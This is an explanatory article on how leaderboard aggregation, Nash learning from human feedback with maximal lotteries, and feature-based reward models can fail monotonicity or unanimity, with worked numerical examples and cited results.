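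Families of similar models are common on real leaderboards. In the sample output that LMArena published with its code, three versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro were in the top six. Arena may retire a model when a newer one in the same series appears, but battles against retired models still count towards the scores of the others. These battles carry information about the remaining models, as Arena explains, and make their scores more precise, but they also mean that a near-copy still affects the other models' scores after it is taken off the list.

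Votes between two models can change the order of two others even without any copies, if some pairs have never met. Suppose A and B have split ten votes evenly. C has met only A and won four of their ten battles, while D has met only B and won five of ten, so D ranks above C. A then beats B three more times. This raises A's rating relative to B's, so C's record against A counts for more relative to D's record against B, and C overtakes D. Again leaving out the penalty, D's lead of 0.41 becomes a deficit of 0.06.

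This is a sensible use of indirect evidence, much as sports rankings account for the strength of a team's opponents. It isn't a failure of monotonicity, since nobody voted for D. Still, a user who likes D best and prefers A to B would have helped D by not voting. If all pairs have met equally often, switching wins between A and B can't change the order of C and D, which depends only on their own win rates.

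### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can also move up a place without any change in how the leaderboard counts votes. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026), lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each version, unless the company withdraws it, and shares the results privately with the company. The company can then release whichever version did best. It can't stop a test of a model that is already public.

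Choosing the best of several versions is a good way to develop a model, but it also favors versions that scored well by luck. In LMArena's sample, the score of an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had a standard error of about 8 points. If a company tested ten equally good versions with that standard error, the highest score would on average be about 12 points too high. In the same sample, 12 points separated fourth place from ninth.

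As a safeguard, Arena labels such a score "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough new votes. These votes have no selection bias, so the inflated score should fall, but by then the company may already have benefited from the publicity of a high rank at launch. Monotonicity doesn't prevent this, because each vote still moves the right score in the right direction and the inflation comes from the company choosing which scores the public sees.

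### Judges that change their verdicts

Many leaderboards use an AI judge in place of users. Developers often fix the judge's version and set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, hoping it will always give the same verdict. Ayyagari (2026) tested this in *Pinned and Still Unstable* by running four judges ten times each on identical answers from ten models. Two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, ask the judge to compare each answer with one from a fixed reference model. They rank the models by win rate, which is monotone because each model's wins affect only its own total.

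The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed its verdict on 4.9% of Arena-Hard comparisons from one run to the next, or about 250 of 5,000, although the models had not changed. Most comparisons got the same verdict in all ten runs. In the 12.5% that did not, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. The other judges ranged from Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which changed 9.7% on AlpacaEval.

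These changes mostly cancelled out over a whole benchmark. For Gemini, the same models made up the top three and the top five in every run. Two Llama models with AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% finished in the opposite order in four of ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent, and its top three on Arena-Hard contained different models in more than half of all pairs of runs.

Ayyagari also tested how many neighbouring places in a ranking reflect a real difference. A ranking of ten models has nine neighbouring pairs. The test repeatedly drew new samples of prompts from the benchmark and counted a pair as distinguishable if the higher model stayed ahead in at least 95% of the samples. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs were indistinguishable on Arena-Hard and four on AlpacaEval. Across all judges, the number of indistinguishable pairs ranged from two to seven. Most of this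 uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts, and even a perfectly consistent judge would have left five to seven pairs indistinguishable on Arena-Hard. The counts also depend on the models, since ten models of very different quality would be easier to separate.

Leaderboards based on human votes have the same problem. In LMArena's sample, OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth, but given its interval, it could have been anywhere from second to ninth, and possibly lower.

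This noise makes a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable for a developer looking for perverse responses. If an edited judging prompt gives a model more wins but the model drops a place, the cause may be a few changed verdicts about its neighbour. Ayyagari recommends at least five reruns per judge, which would show how often such swaps happen without an edit. The choice of aggregation rule still matters, because reruns keep producing small changes that can trigger a failure. A verdict that changes in a model's favour can sometimes count against it under instant runoff, but not under a win rate or a plain Bradley–Terry fit.

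## Nash learning from human feedback

Leaderboards and reward models built on Bradley–Terry scores can put an option first even though a majority prefers another. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method that Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, instead follows majorities by looking for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparison. But it isn't monotone, which means that the trained model can become less likely to give a response when an evaluator ranks that response higher.

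### A game between two policies

Two players each choose a policy for the same prompt. Each policy draws a response at random, and a randomly chosen evaluator says which of the two is better. Let P(x ≻ y) be the share of evaluators who prefer x to y. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, write the first player's problem as

max over π₁, min over π₂, of the average of P(y₁ ≻ y₂)

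where y₁ comes from policy π₁ and y₂ from policy π₂. The first player wants the policy whose worst win rate is as high as possible. Both players choose from the same responses, so neither can guarantee more than 50%. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy does guarantee 50%. When both players use it, neither gains by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

A win rate of at least 50% means an average margin of at least zero, so this policy is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that Nash learning and several variants of it approximate maximal lotteries. Germain Kreweras described such lotteries in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied them in more detail in 1984. Kreweras used only the winner of each head-to-head comparison, while Fishburn's version can also use the size of the margin, as Nash learning does. According to *Consistent Probabilistic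 Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015), economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered the idea.

The lottery is unique if the number of evaluators is odd and none of them reports ties. A linear program finds it quickly for a short list of options, but a language model has too many possible responses to list, so training can only approximate it.

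### What the method gets right

Three of the five evaluators in the painkiller example preferred answer A to each of the others, but the standard method reinforces B. Nash learning always gives A, because any policy that sometimes gave B or C would lose to one that always gave A. For the same reason, it always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one.

The method also gives a sensible answer when there is no Condorcet winner. If three evaluators rank three responses in a perfect cycle, the responses all have the same Borda count. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that chance in training would then push one response's reward slightly above the others, and the model would favour it for no good reason. A maximal lottery instead chooses each response with probability one third.

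The strongest argument for maximal lotteries is a theorem about two kinds of consistency. Population consistency means that if two groups choose the same lottery separately, they also choose it when combined. Composition consistency concerns near-copies, which are options that appear next to each other in every ranking. Adding a near-copy to a group of them must not change the probability of any option outside the group, and the near-copies must divide their joint probability as they would if they were the only options. This is useful for language models, which can phrase one answer in many ways. If most evaluators prefer one of two phrasings, that phrasing gets all of their joint probability.

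Brandl and colleagues proved that, under mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule with both properties. Their proof represented the electorate by the fraction of voters who hold each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extended it to finite numbers of voters, such as a panel of judges. The theorem assumes an unlimited number of possible options. With a fixed finite list, a few other rules also qualify, but their lotteries are still approximately maximal.

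*Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) records that maximal lotteries also avoid a form of the no-show paradox. Suppose an evaluator prefers whichever lottery is more likely to produce the better response when each is drawn once. Let p be the maximal lottery without this evaluator and q the maximal lottery with it. No lottery beats p before the evaluator joins, and q doesn't lose to p afterwards, so the evaluator's ranking must favour q over p or be neutral between them. Joining therefore never hurts the evaluator.

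### How a higher ranking makes a response rarer

Suppose 11 evaluators rank three responses called R, S and P, after rock, scissors and paper:

| Evaluators | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | R, S, P |
| 3 | S, P, R |
| 3 | P, R, S |
| 1 | P, S, R |

R beats S, S beats P, and P beats R, each by seven evaluators to four. All three margins are 3, so the maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. The last evaluator then moves R above S and changes nothing else. R's margin over S grows to 5, and the maximal lottery becomes 3/11 for R, 3/11 for S and 5/11 for P. R's probability has dropped from 33% to 27% because an evaluator ranked it higher.

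For any three-way cycle, we can calculate the probabilities r, s and p of R, S and P from three margins: a for R over S, b for S over P, and c for P over R.

1. Against an opponent that always gives R, the lottery's average margin is c·p − a·s, because P beats R and S loses to it. Against S it is a·r − b·p, and against P it is b·s − c·r.
2. A maximal lottery can't have a negative average margin against anything, so all three of these are zero or more.
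3. Multiply them by r, s and p respectively and add them up, and everything cancels. Each one must therefore be exactly zero if its response has a positive probability.
4. All three responses do have positive probabilities. If the lottery left one out, one of the remaining two would beat the other and take everything, and the missing response or its rival would then beat the lottery.
5. Setting the three margins to zero gives r : s : p = b : c : a.

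Each response's share is therefore proportional to the margin between the other two. R's own wins and losses affect its share only through the total, a + b + c.

P gains in the example because S, the only response that beats it, now loses to R by a larger margin. For S to break even, the policy must contain more P, which S beats, relative to R. R's larger win over S therefore helps P, the only response that beats R.

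In a three-way cycle, this happens whenever R moves above the response it already beats. Moving above the response that beats it has the opposite effect. The last evaluator can do both in turn:

| Last evaluator's ranking | R over S | S over P | P over R | R's share | S's share | P's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, S, R | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| P, R, S | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3/11 | 3/11 | 5/11 |
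| R, P, S | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 5/9 |

Moving R from last place to first leaves its share where it started. The main effect is to transfer probability from S to P.

Five rankings are enough to make Nash learning from human feedback fail, whereas instant runoff needed at least 17 to fail without ties. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, by Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, gives an example in which two voters rank the options A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. B beats C by 3, A beats B by 1, and C beats A by 1, so A's share is 3/5 and B and C get 1/5 each. If one of the first two voters had ranked C above B, all three margins would have been 1 and B's share would have risen to 1/3.

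With more evaluators, the drop can be much larger. Suppose there are 101 evaluators and the three responses form a cycle in which each wins one comparison by 51 to 50, so each has a share of one third. If 49 of the 50 evaluators who ranked S above R now swap them, which they can do without changing any other comparison, R beats S by 100 to 1. R's share then falls to 1/101, or about 1%. P gets 99/101, although it beats R by only one vote and loses to S by one.

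Moving R up can lower its probability of being chosen, but not to zero. Brandl and colleagues report that Jean-François Laslier used monotonicity in 2000 as one of the properties that characterise the set of options with a positive probability. Monotonicity here means that a response in that set stays in it when evaluators move it up.

Adding an evaluator can cause the same kind of harm. If a twelfth evaluator joins the original 11 and ranks the responses R, P, S, the margins become 4, 2 and 2. The shares of R and S each fall to 1/4 and P's rises to 1/2, so the new evaluator has made their top-ranked response less likely. The no-show guarantee still holds, because it protects the evaluator's overall result and not their favourite's share. If one response is drawn from each of the old and new lotteries, each is equally likely to be the one the evaluator ranks higher.

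Removing a response can have a similar effect. Removing S breaks the cycle, so P wins every time and R's probability falls from one third to zero. In *Distortion in Online Voting*, Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) study a property called regularity, under which adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to win. Maximal lotteries don't have this property.

Kreweras's version avoids the failure when there are three responses. It ignores the size of margins, so every three-way cycle gives each response a probability of one third, no matter how large R's margin over S is. A developer could get this version by recording only the majority's choice for each pair. But Brandl, Brandt and Stricker describe a cycle among 100 voters in which B still gets one third even though 97 voters prefer A to B, compared with 4% when margins are included.

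### A monotone alternative

In a table comparing several rules, Kim and colleagues mark maximal lotteries as failing monotonicity and the Borda rule as passing. Under the conditions of the consistency theorem, only maximal lotteries satisfy both population consistency and composition consistency, so no rule can satisfy both and also be monotone.

Kim and colleagues give up those consistency properties and aim for proportionality instead, so that each response's probability is close to the share of evaluators who rank it first. They object that, with two responses, standard training and Nash learning both always give the one the majority prefers, however small the majority. If support for a response falls from 51% to 49%, the model goes from always giving it to never giving it.

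The easiest way to do this is to pick an evaluator at random and use their favourite. This rule, called random dictatorship, is monotone, but it requires everyone's favourite, which can't always be worked out from comparison data. Suppose one panel divides equally between the rankings XYZ, YXZ and ZXY (best first), while two thirds of another panel rank the responses XYZ and one third rank them ZYX. Both panels produce the same vote shares for every pair, yet Y is the favourite of a third of the first panel and of nobody in the second.

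The data do set a limit. Everyone who ranks X first prefers it in every pair, so the share of evaluators whose favourite is X can't be larger than X's share in its worst head-to-head comparison. Kim and colleagues calculate this upper limit, u, for every response and make the policy proportional to it:

probability of X = u(X) / (sum of u over all responses)

Their proof that the policy is monotone is direct. If an evaluator moves X up, X's share can't fall in any of its comparisons, so u(X) can't fall. Rivals can only lose votes to X, and their comparisons with each other don't change, so their limits can't rise. X's probability therefore can't fall.

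In the 11-evaluator example, every response starts with a limit of 4/11 and a probability of one third. When the last evaluator moves R above S, S's limit falls to 3/11 and the others don't change. R's probability rises to 4/11, whereas Nash learning would have cut it to 3/11. The policy now happens to match the true shares of first places.

Under this method, adding a near-copy of one response can lower another response's probability. Suppose half the evaluators prefer R to S and half prefer S, so each response has a probability of 1/2. A developer then adds a second phrasing of S. Every evaluator ranks the two phrasings next to each other, and half prefer the new one. All three responses now have a limit of 1/2, so R's probability drops to one third, although half the evaluators still rank it first.

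### What proportionality costs

Kim and colleagues' method also gives up always choosing the Condorcet winner. They prove that no rule can always give that response a probability of one and also guarantee some probability to every response that anyone ranks first. In the painkiller example, their method gives A 60% and B 40%, so two in five users would see B, even though a majority ranks it below A.

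To soften this, they multiply each u by e^(β × u) before dividing by the total. A larger β moves the policy towards the response with the highest u. At β = 10, A would get 92%, but a Condorcet winner that beats its only rival by 51% to 49% would get just 56%. The policy is monotone at every β because the weight increases with u. As β grows without limit, the method becomes minimax, which always picks a Condorcet winner.

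Kim and colleagues first tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, from which they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons in each of 50 runs. They measured how often a film chosen by each policy beat one chosen at random. To measure proportionality, they divided each film's probability under the policy by its share of first places and took the lowest result.

| Method | Win rate | Proportionality |
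|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method, β = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional method, largest β | 77.8% | 0 |

Full proportionality therefore lowers the win rate by about 18 points. The win rate against a random film favours standard training, since it is the Borda count in another form. The proportional method was much harder to manipulate. A group of people with the same favourite could raise its probability by misreporting, on average by 6.1 points under standard training, 1.2 points under Nash learning and 0.09 points under the proportional method at β = 1.

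They then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In one test, it answered questions about favourite colours, with 1,000 simulated evaluators and ten possible answers. Increasing β from 0 to 1 raised the win rate against the original model from 61.6% to 84.3% and cut proportionality from 0.088 to 0.0003. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model, reached a win rate of 85.7% and a proportionality of 0.

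Even the 0.088 at β = 0 is low. For 20 options and evaluators simulated in the same way, the exact formula guarantees an average of 0.336, and ten options should be easier. Most of the guarantee seems to have been lost when a neural network learned the limits and the policy from samples. The proof of monotonicity also assumes the exact formula, so monotonicity may not hold after training either.

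On a larger set of 52,000 prompts, β made less difference. The evaluators belonged to two simulated groups, split 80% to 20%. When the groups preferred different styles, the win rate rose from 84.0% to 85.3% as β went from 0 to 1, and proportionality fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker effect partly to noise from using another AI model to decide which group each response suited.

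### How often do cycles occur?

Ranking a response higher can lower its probability under Nash learning only if there is no Condorcet winner. When there is one, Nash learning gives it all the probability. Ranking that response higher leaves it the winner, and the other responses already have a probability of zero, which cannot fall.

In elections, a Condorcet winner usually exists. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that majority cycles are possible but probably not widespread. Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker simulated voters in a model where every way of dividing them among the possible rankings is equally likely. The percentages show how often a Condorcet winner existed:

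| Options | 5 voters | 51 voters | 501 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.3% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| 11 | 57.7% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| 21 | 41.7% | 31.8% | 30.9% |

They expect real preferences to produce fewer cycles than this. Another simulation placed 15 voters and the options in a political space. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50.

Comparisons of whole AI models may be more like elections. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, the maximal lottery for LMArena votes put all its probability on a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so there was no cycle at the top.

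These results are weak evidence about training, where the options are responses to one prompt. Measuring cycles there requires several comparisons among the same responses, which many datasets don't have. For example, the 52,000 prompts in Kim and colleagues' experiment had one comparison each. Cycles may be more common than in elections, because a model can give a huge number of responses and a single inconsistent AI judge can create a cycle alone. But many responses are near-copies, which don't create new cycles with the rest. The real rate could be anywhere between the election figures and the bottom row of the table.

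### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Training usually penalizes the policy for moving far from the starting model. In the game, each player's score is reduced by τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between its policy and the starting model. At equilibrium, a response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(w/τ), where w is its win rate against the equilibrium policy.

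If the starting model gives R, S and P equally often, the original 11 rankings leave them at one third each for any τ. After the last evaluator moves R above S, the result depends on τ:

| τ | R | S | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no penalty) | 27.3% | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| 0.01 | 28.4% | 26.3% | 45.3% |
| 0.05 | 32.8% | 24.6% | 42.6% |
| 0.1 | 35.6% | 25.6% | 38.8% |
| 1 | 34.3% | 32.3% | 33.4% |

When the penalty strength τ is above about 0.057, the perverse response disappears and R gains. A strong penalty keeps the opponent close to the starting model, which outputs S a third of the time, so R benefits from beating S more often. With a weak penalty, the opponent can shift from S to P.

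The threshold depends on the margins and the starting model, so a developer can't rely on 0.057 when either one changes. A strong penalty also weakens the reason for using Nash learning. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that such a penalty keeps the policy near a pretrained model that nobody has shown to be aligned with people's preferences.

### Maximal lotteries for evaluation

In February 2026, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* proposed a version for comparing whole models. A company could use the lottery to divide its traffic among models, or treat the models with positive probability as a top tier. Near-copies of a model can change its rivals' positions on a Bradley–Terry leaderboard, but would not do so under the lottery.

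The proposal is mainly about differences between groups of users. In its example, English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, so their preferences form a cycle, and all the margins are equally large. Models 1 and 3 each get about 50% when slightly fewer than half the users are English speakers, but model 1 gets 100% when slightly more than half are.

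A *robust lottery* reduces this sensitivity by maximising the worst win rate over a range of possible user mixes. On LMArena votes grouped by the language of the prompt, it spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. The gap between its win rates on the votes used to compute it and on held-out votes was about two points, compared with about six for the ordinary maximal lottery.

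The proposal lists monotonicity among the properties of robust lotteries, but the word there means that considering more possible user mixes can never raise the guaranteed result. This property doesn't prevent a model from losing probability when evaluators rank it higher. If the developer considers only one mix, a robust lottery is an ordinary maximal lottery, so the example with R, S and P also applies.

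## Reward models that generalise from features of the outputs

Under a plain Bradley–Terry fit, an extra win can only raise a model's leaderboard score, because each model has its own score. Reward models instead score the features of an answer, so they can rate answers nobody has compared. Scoring by features is enough to break monotonicity, even with a single evaluator and no majority cycle.

### How a preferred answer loses points

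*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* gives an example with three options, each described by two numbers. Suppose the first number counts the warnings in an answer about painkillers and the second counts referrals to a doctor. Answer a has one warning, so its features are (1, 0). Answer b has two warnings, (2, 0), and answer c has one referral and no warnings, (0, 1). A linear reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

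score = w₁ × warnings + w₂ × referrals

Both weights start at zero, so the three answers are tied. An evaluator then prefers a to b, and the fit minimises

loss = log(1 + e^−(score of a − score of b)) + ½(w₁² + w₂²)

1. The score of a is w₁ and the score of b is 2w₁, so a's lead over b is −w₁.
2. To put a ahead, the fit has to make w₁ negative.
3. The penalty on large weights stops w₁ at about −0.40.
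4. The scores are now −0.40 for a, −0.80 for b and 0 for c.

The evaluator only preferred one warning to two, but the fitted model deducts points for every warning, including the one in a. Answer c, which the evaluator never saw, now ranks first. If a policy starts with equal probabilities and uses these scores with β = 1, a's probability drops from 33% to 32% and c's rises to 47%. More support for a lowers its score further. If ten evaluators prefer a to b, a's score falls to −1.63 and b's to −3.27.

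Option a loses ground against the other options, but it does gain on b. Its lead over b grows from 0 to 0.40, and the model now predicts that a would beat b 60% of the time. Bareilles and colleagues proved that, for linear scores with a penalty of this kind, adding any number of comparisons that favour one option over another never shrinks the favoured option's lead over the other.

A vote for a over b lowers a's score whatever other comparisons are in the data, because a's features minus b's are (−1, 0), the negative of a's own features.

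### Which features are safe

When the first vote ranks a above b, it moves the weights in the direction of a's features minus b's. This changes a's score in proportion to a·a − a·b, where the dot product a·b multiplies matching features and adds the results. The score falls if a·b is larger than a·a, as it is here, where a·a is 1 and a·b is 2.

The test fails when the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors is larger than the ratio of the shorter length to the longer. The preferred answer's score then falls if its vector is the shorter one, and the rejected answer's score rises if the preferred answer's vector is the longer one. Two answers to the same prompt are probably similar in most respects. If their cosine similarity is 0.95, the test fails whenever one vector is more than about 5% longer than the other.

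Earlier comparisons can make a vote harmful even if it would have been harmless as the first vote. Suppose the features only record whether an answer gives a warning and whether it names a dose. Answer a names a dose, (0, 1), b does both, (1, 1), and c gives a warning, (1, 0). Each pair has already received four votes, split evenly, so all the scores are zero. A new vote for a over b lowers the weight on warnings, which also lowers c. Because a and c tied in the earlier votes, the fit lowers the weight on doses too, to keep their scores close. The scores become −0.06 for a, −0.23 for b and −0.17 for c. Answer a now leads b and c but has fallen below any answer with neither feature, which still scores 0.

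Either of these features would be safe alone. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* uses the same three feature vectors to show that two safe sets can fail when a developer combines them. It then identifies a class of features, called *diffusion embeddings*, that are safe with any set of comparisons. The test for them is as follows:

1. Compute the dot product of every pair of options, including each option with itself, and arrange the results in a square table.
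2. Add the same positive number λ to every entry on the diagonal.
3. Invert the table as a matrix.
4. Check that every entry off the diagonal is zero or negative, and that each diagonal entry is larger than the combined size of the other entries in its row.
5. The check must succeed for every positive λ.

In the example with counted warnings, λ = 0.5 gives b a row of −0.73, 0.55 and 0. The diagonal entry, 0.55, is too small, so these features fail.

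The name comes from an analogy with heat. Each score is a temperature, and metal rods connect the options. The off-diagonal entries determine how well each rod conducts, and any excess on the diagonal is a leak to surroundings at temperature zero. Every comparison in the data adds another rod. A new vote for a over b works like a pump that moves heat from b to a. Option a can't get colder, and it warms at least as much as any other option, for the same reason as in the spring network for leaderboard scores. In the failing example, b's leak is negative, so the colder b gets, the more heat it loses, and it draws some of that heat from a.

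A short proof uses a random walker that moves along the rods until it leaks out somewhere. Heating b raises a's temperature in proportion to the chance that a walker starting at b leaks out at a. This walker has to reach a first, so its chance can't be higher than that of a walker starting at a. Heating a and cooling b by the same amount therefore can't lower a's temperature.

Categories pass the test if each option belongs to exactly one. An option's score is then its category's score plus its own correction. The paper's example is YouTube videos grouped by channel. If a and b come from different channels and a wins one comparison, a gets 0.52 and b gets −0.52, using the same penalty as before and equal scales for the two parts. Another video from a's channel, which nobody has compared, gets 0.26, so the model generalises without losing monotonicity. In simulations with 20 options, the model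 needed far fewer comparisons than a plain Bradley–Terry fit to reach the same accuracy.

A developer could fix the painkiller example by treating "one warning" and "two warnings" as separate categories. A vote for a over b would then raise the score of all answers with one warning, but the model would learn nothing about answers with three. The guarantee also doesn't extend to options sorted by a second set of categories, such as topic as well as channel. The paper gives a five-option example of this in which all the feature vectors have the same length, so rescaling features to equal length doesn't always prevent the problem either.

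Features chosen without regard to monotonicity are often unsafe. If the features of two options are independent draws from a normal distribution, the two-option test implies that they are safe 50% of the time with one feature, 71% with two and 99% with ten. With more options, every pair has to pass the test, and with ten features and 100 options, about 50 of the 4,950 pairs would fail. In the paper's simulations, which had up to 15 options and 15 features, random features were likewise usually safe when they far outnumbered the options and rarely safe when the options far outnumbered them.

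Giving each option a private feature makes success more likely. For any given set of comparisons, the scores become monotone if the developer shrinks the shared features enough relative to the private ones. But the less the shared features count, the less the model can predict about answers nobody has compared.

### When the reward overrules everyone

Requiring linear scores can also make a rule override a unanimous preference. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) introduced *linear social choice*, in which each evaluator ranks options by a linear score and the aggregation rule must also return a ranking based on a linear score. They proved that a Bradley–Terry fit can then rank one option above another even though every evaluator prefers the second. The same holds for a broad class of similar fitting methods. This violates what economists call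 Pareto optimality, which every standard voting rule satisfies when it is free to return any ranking.

The cause is easiest to see in Hollender and Kraiczy's small example with one evaluator. The options are d = (1, 0), e = (0, 0) and f = (−0.1, 0.1). The evaluator gives the first feature a weight of 0.2 and the second a weight of 1, so the options are worth 0.20, 0 and 0.08, and the ranking is d, f, e. A fit to the three pairwise comparisons in this ranking, with the same penalty as before, gives values of 0.65 for d, 0 for e and −0.06 for f, so it ranks e above f although the only evaluator prefers f.

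Hollender and Kraiczy attribute this to a limit on how large the weights can be. Their version fixes the total length of the weights, and the penalty has a similar effect. Two of the three comparisons involve d, which differs from e and f by a large amount, mainly in the first feature. Getting those two right reduces the loss a lot, so the fit puts its limited weight on the first feature. Options e and f differ so little that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss.

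With several evaluators, the budget on the weights applies even without a penalty. When the evaluators disagree about a pair, the loss includes one term that grows if the first option leads by a lot and another that grows if the second does, and both terms keep the weights small.

The example of Ge and colleagues works this way, with six options in three near-identical pairs and two groups of evaluators who disagree about everything except the order within one pair. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the published proof contains a wrong value, which can be corrected. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a version with working numbers, in which 60% of evaluators value both features equally and 40% want as little of the first as possible. All of them prefer an option with feature values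 (−0.01, 0.02) to one with (0, 0). The best-fitting reward model puts nearly all its weight on the first feature, so it ranks (0, 0) higher.

With 2,000 noisy comparisons for each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit contradicted the unanimous preference in all 30 of Rawat's runs. The failure became more common as the data grew, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help. These runs don't show how often the problem occurs in practice, because the example is designed to fail. The mistake also involved two nearly identical options at the bottom of the majority's ranking and didn't change which option came first.

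A mistake about two near-copies can still matter in training, because the same weights apply to answers that are much further apart. In the example with d, e and f, an answer at (−10, 10) would be worth 8 to the evaluator, far more than d, but the fitted model scores it at −6.3. Training on this reward would steer the policy away from the kind of answer the evaluator values most.

### Other rules and larger models

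Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the options that some linear score could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most head-to-head wins. The rule respects unanimity by construction. It also keeps a winner in first place when an evaluator moves that winner up, because the change can only add to the winner's head-to-head wins and to the unanimous preferences in its favour. In Rawat's simulation, the rule never reversed the pair that all evaluators ranked the same way.

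The rule requires the majority's choice for every pair on a fixed list and a record of which choices are unanimous. Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule based only on majority choices can always respect unanimity, so developers who keep only the majority label for each comparison can't avoid the problem.

Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a separate correction to each option's linear score and look for the smallest corrections that satisfy every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. Like a private feature, a correction can't help score an answer that nobody has compared, so they also train the linear part to make fewer mistakes without corrections. On the real dataset *Machine Deliberation*, the linear part violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

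Hollender and Kraiczy prove that polynomials can fail too by choosing options for which the extra flexibility cannot improve the fit. For a given degree, they position most of the options so that a linear score achieves the lowest loss that any scores could, and no other polynomial of that degree does as well. They then add a near-copy of one option, which every evaluator prefers to the original but the fitted score ranks lower. The construction needs only three evaluators, with eight options for degree two and 112 for degree ten.

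They prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer, any fixed width of at least two, and a suitable limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that it also holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind language models. The number of options in the proof grows with the cube of the width. The proof uses 27 options for a width of two, but would need about 100 billion for a width of 4,096, far more than any developer could compare. Large networks might fail with much less data, but the proof doesn't show this.

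### Spreading the comparisons evenly

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a fitted linear reward can respect every unanimous preference, including those about options that nobody compared. Their result requires that at least two evaluators have different priorities, and that the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all span the same distance.

The proof treats each set of weights as an arrow. With evenly spread comparisons, an evaluator's loss depends only on the length of the fitted arrow and its angle to the evaluator's own arrow. Suppose every evaluator prefers to move in some direction and the fitted arrow points away from it. Turning the fitted arrow towards that direction, without changing its length, can then bring it closer to every evaluator's arrow at once. This lowers every evaluator's loss, so the original arrow can't have been the best fit.

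Both conditions matter, as the example with d, e and f shows:

| Comparison data | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0.65 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Rescaled to equal distances | 0.43 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Rescaled, with e against f counted twice | 0.26 | 0 | 0.03 |
| The evaluator's own scores | 0.20 | 0 | 0.08 |

Rescaling removes most of the error, but two of the three comparisons still point in almost the same direction. Counting the third comparison twice restores the evaluator's ranking. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest looking for such imbalances with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. A developer can then rescale or reweight the comparisons, or collect more in the underrepresented directions.

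Hollender and Kraiczy present this mainly as a remedy for training on written principles, since a handful of principles will often agree about a pair of answers, while hundreds of human annotators seldom will. One limit is that real answers may not vary in every direction. Hollender and Kraiczy also leave open how many comparisons would be enough, and they ask when rebalancing is justified, since some comparisons may be common because they matter more in use. Even with perfectly balanced data, a majority can be overruled, and *a* would still lose points in the example with counted warnings.

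### Reward models with learned features

A typical reward model is a language model whose last layer produces one score from several thousand internal features. If the developer freezes those features and trains only the last layer, the model is linear and all of these results apply. But training usually changes the features too.

Part of the analysis carries over for a small training step, with the feature vector replaced by the gradient of an answer's score, which is the rate at which the score changes with each parameter. Bareilles and colleagues show that one small step on a comparison always increases the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, unless the gradient of that lead is zero. The preferred answer's own score is sure to rise if its gradient has a positive dot product with the gradient of the lead, which is the same test as checking that a·a − a·b is positive.

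They consider it "highly unlikely" that language models always pass, because their guarantee requires a condition on a table with a row for every possible response. This doesn't prove that models sometimes fail, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a model could always pass without meeting it. The argument is more convincing because researchers observe falling probabilities in direct preference optimisation.

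Learning the features doesn't remove disagreement among evaluators either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how features determine which disagreements a reward model can detect. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next by two votes to one. If the features can't distinguish two of them, the model has to predict an even split between them. If the features distinguish all three, no set of scores can reproduce the cycle.

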